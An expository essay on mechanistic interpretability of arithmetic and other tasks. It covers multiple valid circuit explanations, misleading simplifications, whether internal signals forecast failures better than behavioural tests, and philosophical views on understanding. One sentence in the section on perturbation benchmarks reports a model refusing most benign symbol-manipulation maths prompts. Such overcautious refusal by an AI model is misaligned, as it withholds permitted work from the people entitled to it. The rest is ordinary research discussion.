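Even if every label is accurate, a different explanation might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p".

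The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the neurons in each circuit could represent. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, as distributed alignment search does. They started with two procedures for computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each procedure's intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match values to neurons so that every swap gave the predicted output, including some for each procedure. They therefore couldn't tell from perfect interchange intervention accuracy which procedure the network used.

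Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with procedures. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because fewer neurons were available for each gate. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

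Many of these explanations describe the same procedure matched to different neurons, so the totals overstate how much the explanations differ. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation can be checked on few cases. Arithmetic provides tens of thousands of problems, but language models are also much larger, so more explanations may fit.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Two explanations that agree on familiar inputs can both be useful for those inputs. But their usefulness doesn't settle whether a model adds with separate heuristics or one trigonometric method, since the two explanations could lead to different predictions for larger numbers.

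### Different circuits, same computation

Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but the circuits found in them also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes in the data or the search settings produce very different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of method and concluded that the evidence for individual circuits did not hold up when those choices changed.

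The study by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggests a less worrying interpretation. They used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D A B C" and has to continue with "D". They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, even two circuits found with equally common tokens shared less than 40% of their combined connections.

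Yet the circuits seemed to do the same thing. Connections found only with one group of tokens, such as rare tokens, helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own. If the circuits did different things, these connections should have helped mainly with their own group. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a check that the tests could detect a real difference, they distinguished two rules that used different components in small transformers trained to follow them.

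The search therefore seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections. Such results can support a claim about the mechanism, but they don't show that these particular parts are the only ones that matter. A bag of heuristics should produce this kind of variation because many overlapping rules favour the same answer, so a different selection of neurons might work as well as the one Nikankin and colleagues kept.

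In a second experiment, Yavuz measured how much of a neuron group is necessary. Answering the riddle "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps: identifying Simba, then identifying his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba into the riddle, and three small models then ranked Simba above Scar. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. Across the three models, copying the full group changed the top-ranked answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the same change. This was more common when the right answer had originally led by only a small margin.

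### When a simplified model misleads

An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, and what it leaves out may matter only on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) by running simplified versions of networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

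The second attention layer chooses a closing bracket by searching for the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues reduced the vectors it uses for this search to the few directions in which they varied most. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting level was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the new patterns required.

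Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading some attention over others. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

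A similar gap appeared in networks trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head that helps to repeat earlier words left 75% of correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap. All these networks were small, and each test simplified only one part.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why simplification can lose useful information. In one network, two main directions were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

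The analysis of arithmetic neurons carries a similar risk. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their average effect on problems with inputs up to 300, so they could easily have missed a neuron that matters only for rare problems or larger numbers. Faithfulness on the original range could still be high without that neuron.

### From one model to another

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. They cite evidence that a model's random starting point can affect even high-level findings. They argue that researchers should explain how training produces a mechanism, because that explanation could apply to every model trained in the same way.

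It also isn't obvious when two models have the same mechanism, since neuron 500 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

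Trott compared when and where attention heads that look at the previous token appear in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position varied more, especially between sizes. A finding about when a head appears can therefore carry over to another model even if a finding about its position does not.

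The arithmetic results hold fairly well across models in the function of neurons and the depth at which the answer appears. All four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied had heuristic neurons, and probes could first recover the answer between 44% and 61% of the way through each model's layers. They tracked development during training only in Pythia-6.9B, so there is no comparable evidence on timing.

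A mechanism found in one model may be absent from a weaker one. Baeumel and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, attention passes on the inputs and the MLPs combine them. They did not find this division of roles in GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic. After Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL extra training on addition, its attention and MLP layers had different roles. Training can therefore change the mechanism even when the architecture stays the same.

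### Checks that make an explanation stronger

A basic check is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of theirs with 100 random ones, and the discovered circuit always did better. But Yavuz's test with questions about capitals shows that a group of neurons can pass this check without holding anything specific to the question. Yavuz therefore recommends also replacing activations with those from similar prompts that have different answers.

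Controls matter for labels and probes too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used a standard method to predict properties of words from a model's embeddings. The method seemed to work almost as well with false information. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

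An intervention is more convincing if researchers predict a specific new answer, as when Du and colleagues edited neurons to turn 136 into 137. Such results still need controls. In Yavuz's riddles, copying activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the original effect was general disruption.

Replication should cover different models, random starting points and sets of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it.

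Tests on new inputs are especially important for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, researchers could select neurons using inputs up to 300, then test them on 726 − 568, where each number is still a single token. The answer is again 158, so neurons that respond to the result should still promote it, while those that respond only to small inputs should not. If the full model solved such problems but the selected neurons were no longer enough to produce the answers, the explanation would be missing something the model uses.

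## Whether looking inside predicts failures that ordinary tests miss

The proposed test on 726 − 568 would show whether neurons selected on small numbers also account for the model's answers on larger ones. It would also test a forecast if the researchers first wrote down which new problems they expected the model to get wrong, based only on what they learned from the old ones. Such a forecast would be valuable because people often use models on inputs nobody has tested.

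### What counts as a forecast

To make a forecast in this sense, researchers must identify the mechanism on familiar inputs, commit to a prediction before running the model on new ones, and compare that prediction with one based on the model's behaviour alone.

Suppose researchers find that a model's range neurons respond only when the first number is below 300, and predict that the model will do worse on 726 − 568 than on 226 − 68. They could have predicted this without looking inside the model, since models usually do worse on larger numbers. Predicting that the model's answer to 726 − 568 will still end in 8 but fall in the wrong range would add more, unless the model's earlier mistakes already showed that pattern.

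Explaining an error after it happens is easier than predicting it. If a model answers 168 instead of 158, researchers can search thousands of neurons for some that favoured 168, and they will probably find a few. That may help them repair the model, but it is weak evidence that they could have predicted the error. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers predict what happens when someone changes part of the model. That is a harder test than explaining a known error, but it doesn't show what the model will do with an untried input.

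### Sentences designed to mislead GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to predict a model's failures from its mechanism. They studied the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about John and Mary at the store with "Mary". They found that some attention heads detect which name has already appeared, and others pass this information to the heads that write the answer. Those heads then attend less to the repeated name and copy the other one.

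If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. The researchers therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John:

| Sentences | Average lead of the right name (logits) | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|
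| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does no harm. The failure depends on which name that sentence repeats, as the circuit suggests. But the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of the difficult cases, so it can't be relying on repetition alone. The heads that pass on the signal also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

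Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. They didn't compare their approach with a search that ignores the model's internals, so the experiment shows that studying a circuit can help researchers find a failure, but not that it does so better than ordinary testing.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests predictions on many models at once. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of brackets as true or false. The training sequences fit two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier partner:

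| Sequence | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
|)(() | Yes | No | Only in the final test |

All the models learned to judge familiar sequences almost perfectly. On 1,000 sequences of the third kind, some models answered "true", following the counting rule, and others answered "false", following the nesting rule.

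A third group of 18 models, all with a single layer and trained without weight decay, judged these sequences by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar sequences, because it would have given the wrong answer for half of the false ones. A test on familiar sequences would therefore not have revealed it. The researchers think that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs.

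The researchers looked at a model's attention on familiar sequences to predict which rule it would follow. At the end of a sequence, where the model gives its answer, some attention heads separate the positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones from all the others. In "())(()", only the third position meets this condition. The researchers counted a head as tracking the nesting if it made this separation on at least 80% of the relevant sequences.

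Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the unfamiliar sequences. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had the head, so finding it predicts a model's behavior better than not finding it does.

The researchers also made predictions for models they had set aside, and scored them with a measure called AUC-ROC. This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the nesting heads with 15 general statistics about attention, and with a baseline that used only the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay:

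| Information used | Models chosen at random | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen models with the same depth and weight decay, those settings alone gave the best prediction. For new combinations of the two, the settings were almost useless, but the internal signals still had some predictive value.

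These results meet the requirements for a forecast better than most, but the baseline omits the simplest behavioural test. Anyone who had thought of sequences like "())(()" could have run a few through the model to see which rule it followed. The attention patterns would be more useful if nobody knew which unfamiliar inputs to try, but the researchers knew both rules before they decided what to look for.

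### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

The researchers then tested whether the models used these heads to apply the rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly and measured how often the models still rejected badly nested sequences. Accuracy fell in models whose heads had favoured the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones on the unfamiliar sequences, and rose in models whose heads' preference had depended on the end of the sequence.

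Heads of the latter type are more common in models that follow the nesting rule, yet they work against it. When the researchers instead grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar sequences, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. One reason is that a quarter of the heads with a changing preference switch to the other type on unfamiliar sequences.

On familiar sequences, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Someone who tested the heads only on those sequences might have concluded that they hardly matter, and the same mistake is possible with arithmetic circuits.

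A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different questions. Heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary again predicted which rule a model would follow, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out models, but ablating these heads changed almost nothing.

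Finding such a head only slightly improves the odds that a model follows the main-clause rule. Of the models with one, 76% followed the rule, and the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did.

### Checking each answer from the inside

Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a single answer from a language model is correct. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks for which earlier studies had proposed at least part of a mechanism:

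| Task | What the model has to do | Variable in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that occurs only once | Whether that name comes first or second |
| Prices | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| Exam questions | Choose among several options | Position of the chosen option |
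| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction to hide its knowledge of the books | Whether to refuse |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with distributed alignment search. This search uses familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find a subspace that holds the variable. For the names task, swapping this subspace between prompts should change whether the model gives the first or second name.

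Suppose a new prompt contains Chinese names and the model answers with the second one. The researchers save the subspace from this run and copy it into a familiar prompt about Ann and Bob, in that order. If the subspace really holds "second", the model should now answer Bob. They repeat this with k familiar prompts and compute:

score = number of swaps that give the expected answer / k

If nine out of ten swaps work, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer differently than it does on familiar prompts, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the answer is wrong.

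The general form of the method takes the expected result from the model's own answer, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It can therefore miss some errors. For example, if the model places a city in the wrong country and its internal variable holds that same country, every swap may work as expected. For the names task, the researchers also allow the expected position to come from the prompt, which amounts to knowing the right answer and could make the task much easier for the method.

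Their other method, value probing, takes less computation. They train a linear classifier to read the variable from the subspace, for example to distinguish "first" from "second". For a new prompt, they predict whether the model will answer correctly from the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives 0.98 to "second", they predict a correct answer, but if it gives only 0.55, the activation lies close to the boundary between the two values and they predict an error.

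The researchers compared both methods with two kinds of baseline. One is the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. The other is a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers, using activations chosen without knowing the mechanism, such as those at the end of the prompt.

### Where the mechanism helps

For the main test, the researchers changed the prompts in ten ways that lowered accuracy. They gave each method equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUC-ROC here is the probability that a method scores a right answer above a wrong one. The table shows one change for each task:

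| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Best baseline | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Different example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

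Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable.

The gains were small for the exam questions and the Harry Potter task. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, but the known mechanism concerns only how the model picks an option, not what it knows about the subjects. For the reworded Harry Potter question, the lead of 0.033 is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 0.056.

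On familiar prompts, predicting failures often did not require knowing the mechanism. In the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. After the currency sign changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while the simulation's fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signs of error that disappeared with the new format.

The cities task shows the same contrast in more detail. The prompt contained two worked examples with cities from a single country, and the model had to name the country of a city in a different one. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence predicted errors about as well as the simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and confidence predicted errors much less well (0.739), while the simulation predicted them almost as well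 as before (0.931).

This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help detect wrong answers when prompts change, but the method doesn't predict which prompts will cause failures. It has to run the model on each new input, and again for every familiar prompt used in a swap. If an answer has 98 tokens, ten swaps take about 980 passes through the model instead of 98. The researchers chose the ten prompt changes because they had already seen accuracy fall, so ordinary tests found the difficult inputs and the internal method then sorted the answers.

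### Does the signal have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues found that the parts of the model that affect the answer were the most reliable predictors, whereas in the bracket models some signals that predicted a rule worked against it. The two studies predict different things. Checking the part of a model that produced an answer helps in judging that answer, but a pattern that is only a side effect may be enough to guess which rule a model has learned, if models with that rule tend to develop it.

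A causal role isn't enough to make a representation useful for predicting failures either. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it was right. They suspect the model computes these representations correctly even when a later step goes wrong. For example, an attention head that copies 226 to the equals sign may be essential to a subtraction and still work correctly when the model gets the answer wrong.

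Prediction becomes harder when researchers don't design the prompts. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from attention patterns whether code models had completed real Java programs correctly. Their accuracy was between 55% and 70%, depending on what the model had to fill in. Guessing would reach 50% if right and wrong completions are equally common.

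### What tests find without looking inside

Ordinary tests have found many failures on unfamiliar inputs. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school word problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new versions required the same reasoning, but most of the 25 models tested did worse on them.

Adding clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. When the problem also mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, both Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Even showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause generally didn't restore their accuracy.

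The researchers designed this test without analyzing any circuits. They concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. A heuristic such as "subtract the number mentioned after 'but'" would explain the kiwi error, but so would a general procedure that wrongly treats an irrelevant fact as relevant. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

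Later work has weakened part of the evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numerals in each problem, and found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When they took number size into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

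The remaining failures had no common cause. In the small model phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests trouble with calculation. In gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples listed all the given quantities first, which suggests trouble keeping track of what each number refers to. Długosz and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses that methods such as activation patching would have to confirm. They did not retest the problems with irrelevant clauses.

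*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) does address those clauses, and investigates which parts of a model are responsible when it fails to ignore one. This explains the failure after the fact, because the behavioural test had already found it. The work could still lead to a prediction if those parts also behaved unusually on kinds of problem not yet tested.

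Newer models withstand some changes much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as breaking words into separate characters. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, but the model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

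Other changes still lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. On clean text, the model did about equally well with and without such reasoning. Accuracy fell most on school word problems. These results concern only typing errors, so they don't show whether irrelevant details, such as the small size of some kiwis, would still mislead the models.

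Unlike mechanistic analysis, behavioural tests work on models whose internals are not public, and they can be systematic. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of changes at five levels of severity to the same 100 word problems. But researchers have to choose the families, and the tests would miss a failure outside them. Knowing the mechanism could help them choose what to vary, as knowing the circuit did in GPT-2.

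### Prediction as a condition for evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models. Its claims would have to be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across repeated analyses and changes in the data) and predictive (they forecast what the model will do under conditions nobody has examined yet).

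A hypothetical translation model illustrates the need for prediction. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations fit sentences like those in the training data, but they predict different translations for a sentence about a female doctor.

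The arithmetic neurons raise the same problem. A neuron labelled "the first number is small" might respond to the number's size or to its having few digits. These two descriptions overlap heavily on inputs up to 300, so only a test on numbers where they differ can show which one to use for predictions.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three conditions. For prediction, they give a "maybe" to probing and to sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are each active on few inputs. They judge that attention patterns meet none of the conditions. The bracket experiment suggests that this judgement is too sweeping, because attention patterns on familiar sequences predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But that experiment used small models and an artificial task, and the patterns were only moderately reliable predictors when the training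 settings were new.

A method for evaluating a model should predict how the model will behave in use. It is less reasonable to require predictions from methods used for other purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to correct a known error needs to find its cause, and may not care whether the same analysis would have predicted it.

The three conditions also don't require a comparison with behavioural tests. A claim could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, yet predict only what someone could have found with much less work by trying a few prompts. Huang and colleagues' comparison with the model's own confidence is therefore important. Without it, an AUC-ROC of 0.932 for the Vietnamese examples would look like a success for the mechanistic analysis, although confidence predicted just as well.

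### Forecasts and explanations in arithmetic

Few of the findings about arithmetic and unit comparisons are forecasts in this sense. The table sorts the main ones:

| Finding | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with irregular embeddings cause extra addition errors in Llama 3 1B | Close to a forecast | A probe singled out the numbers without using any sums |
| Looking one digit ahead gives the right carry half the time in ambiguous sums | Partly failed prediction | These sums were the hard ones, but models got 71% to 86% right |
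| Addition errors are most common when the carry potential is near a whole number | Explanation after the fact | The researchers fitted the noise level to observed errors |
| The same noise formula describes multiplication errors | Failed prediction | It fitted worse than a flat line |
| Wrong answers have too few matching heuristics | Failed prediction | They had more matching neurons on average |
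| Heuristic neurons promote the right answer too weakly when the model errs | Explanation after the fact | The researchers already knew which answers were wrong |
| Conflicting number and unit cues account for errors in close comparisons | Explanation after the fact | The regressions used preferences the model had already shown |
| Activations from code repair errors in symbols | Explanation after the fact | Each repair starts from a known error |

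The finding about irregular embeddings comes closest to predicting failures that ordinary tests miss, because the signal doesn't depend on the model's answers. But it covers only a small share of the errors, and the same reasoning would wrongly predict trouble for OLMo 2 32B.

The lookahead account also deserves some credit, because its figures for sums of more than two numbers were mostly accurate. But someone could have proposed a rule as simple as "check only the next column" by studying the wrong answers, without looking inside the model.

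The heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B could provide a better test. Researchers could use the neurons' labels and typical strengths to estimate how far each answer should lead its closest rival. Before running any subtractions, they could list the ones where the lead should be smallest, along with the wrong answer they expect for each. A simple baseline would be the error rate on similar problems, such as those with the same final digits or a result in the same range. The model's own confidence would be a harder baseline to beat, since it scored 0.935 on familiar prompts in the names task without any knowledge of the mechanism.

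## What a bag of heuristics implies about understanding

Llama3-8B gets 96% of subtractions up to 300 right, apparently by adding up the effects of many partial rules. People disagree about what understanding requires, so it is harder to settle whether the model understands subtraction than whether researchers can predict its next error. If understanding requires only the right behaviour, the neurons are irrelevant and the 96% accuracy mostly settles the question.

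### A machine that looks up its side of the conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the purely behavioural view by imagining a machine that holds typed conversations for an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what a particular person would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far by both sides, picks one at random and prints its next line.

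Block's machine has a sensible answer to anything anyone could type, but he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer in advance. A chess player could create a similar illusion by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

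Block's argument rules out intelligence only for systems with certain kinds of internal process. Block accepts that Martians whose internal processes are very different from ours could be intelligent. According to Block, the list machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but Block admits to being unable to say much more about it. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even this narrow conclusion, arguing that what counts against the machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its internal processes.

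For subtraction, the equivalent of Block's list is a complete table of answers. A bag of heuristics is not such a table, and no programmer wrote its rules. Block's argument is a reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't settle whether a bag of heuristics is rich enough to count as understanding.

### Plus or quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an example. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now answers 68 + 57 with 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean another function, "quus":

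x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what they meant all along.

Kripke thought that looking inside a person wouldn't settle which function they mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the facts he considered and rejected include the person's dispositions to answer and an inner machine that carries out addition. A real machine is finite and can break down, and we can call a wrong output a breakdown only if we already know which function the machine should compute.

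Researchers can ask the more modest question of which procedure a language model runs and what it will answer next, whatever it may mean by "+". Evidence can help answer that. A network that computed quus would need some parts that respond when a number reaches 57, and removing them should restore ordinary sums. Within a limited range, behaviour alone could settle the question. For Llama3-8B, only 500,500 additions have both single-token inputs and a single-token answer, so researchers could run them all, but they couldn't run every addition if the numbers could be any length.

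Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data like the person's past sums. They argue that a high score, even on unfamiliar inputs, can't establish that a model has acquired the rule, because it only adds cases to a finite list. A model that had acquired the rule should also work on longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually.

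They tested this by training a small Qwen3 model on additions of up to 20 digits. One version used ordinary text. Another also received a wave-based code for the value of each number, with extra training signals about its size, columns and carries. A third received labels that show which digits belong in the same column. The table gives the share of sums that each version got completely right:

| Version | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
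|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Number code and extra signals | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column labels contain no rule for carrying, yet they raise accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to about a third. Part of the collapse therefore seems to come from trouble lining up digits. Barman and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a sign that finite training doesn't determine how the rule should extend.

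The collapse is good evidence that these models did not learn a procedure that works reliably for numbers of all lengths. But the collapse does not follow from Kripke's argument, which would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake. The sceptic can always define a new quus that differs from plus only for numbers longer than any the model has added correctly.

### Compact models, mixed mechanisms and chains of rules

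Researchers who accept that the mechanism matters still disagree about what a bag of heuristics shows. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts it with a "world model", which *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes as capturing causes in a compressed, easy-to-use form instead of relying on a large set of statistical associations. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, is an example because anyone can turn it and see where the planets will be. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions, but it needed circles that moved on other circles.

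Mitchell thinks OthelloGPT is closer to Ptolemy if it really tracks the board with many local rules. Such rules can predict legal moves almost perfectly on the standard 8 × 8 board, but they couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board. Mitchell also suggests why networks might work this way. People have limited working memory and energy, so they have to find compact models, while a network with very many parameters can store a huge number of specific rules. The small networks that add modulo 113 fit this idea, since weight decay pushed them from memorisation to a compact method.

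*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of understanding, each with its own type of internal evidence. Conceptual understanding means that a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in many languages and to pictures. State-of-the-world understanding means that a model represents the current state of the world and can update that representation. Principled understanding, the highest kind, requires a compact procedure that replaces many separate facts. The paper's main example is the network that adds modulo 113.

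The two views are closer on Othello than they seem. Researchers changed OthelloGPT's internal record of who owned a piece, and the model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Mitchell accepts that the model uses this record but doubts that it is compact. Beckmann and Queloz count the record as state-of-the-world understanding, although they also describe the local rules.

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some principled and others shallow, and regard the mixture as a reason for distrust. In one of their examples, models are more likely to accept the argument "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid one about apples, "vegetations" and institutions. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond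 to the content can override it. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, researchers who find a good mechanism in a model also have to show that it prevails over the others.

Nikankin and colleagues set out to ask whether models learn general algorithms or memorise their training data. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the team, later described the bag of heuristics as "kind of in between" in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025). This makes sense if it refers to how many problems each mechanism covers. An entry in a memorised table covers one problem, the neuron for 150 to 180 covers thousands, and the school method covers all of them. A bag of heuristics can generalise to a subtraction that never occurred in the training text, but only if enough of its rules apply.

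A bolder hypothesis among interpretability researchers is that a network contains only heuristics and needs nothing else, because later layers can apply rules to the results of earlier ones. School addition gives this idea some support, since it is an algorithm made entirely of small local rules. In each column, one looks up the sum of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. No single case can add long numbers, but together they can add numbers of any length if one works from right to left and passes on each carry.

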